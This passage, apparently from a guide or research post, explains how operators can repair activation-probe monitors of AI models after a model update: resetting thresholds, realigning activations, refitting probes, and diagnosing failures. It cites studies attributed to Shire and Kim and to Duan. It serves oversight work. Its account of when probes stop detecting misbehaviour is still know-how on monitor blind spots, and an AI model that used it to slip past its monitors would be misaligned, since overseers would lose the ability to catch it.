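The threshold is the first thing to adjust because it is often the only thing an update has broken. In Shire and Kim's tests, refitting the monitor typically raised AUROC by only about 0.002, even though the frozen threshold was producing the wrong false-positive rate.

Realignment comes next because it was enough for every monitor that needed repair in Duan's study. The operator still has to reset the threshold afterwards. When Shire and Kim realigned activations by regularised least squares, the false-positive rate at the old threshold missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases. An operator who still has the original training examples can reasonably skip realignment and go straight to refitting.

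How a refitted probe fails shows whether new data would help. If it does well on the old test set but misses new misbehaviour, the training examples no longer represent what the model does, and the operator should collect new ones. If it fails on the old test set too, the signal may be missing from that layer, so the operator should try other layers before paying for labels. If no layer works, the money is better spent on a text-based monitor.
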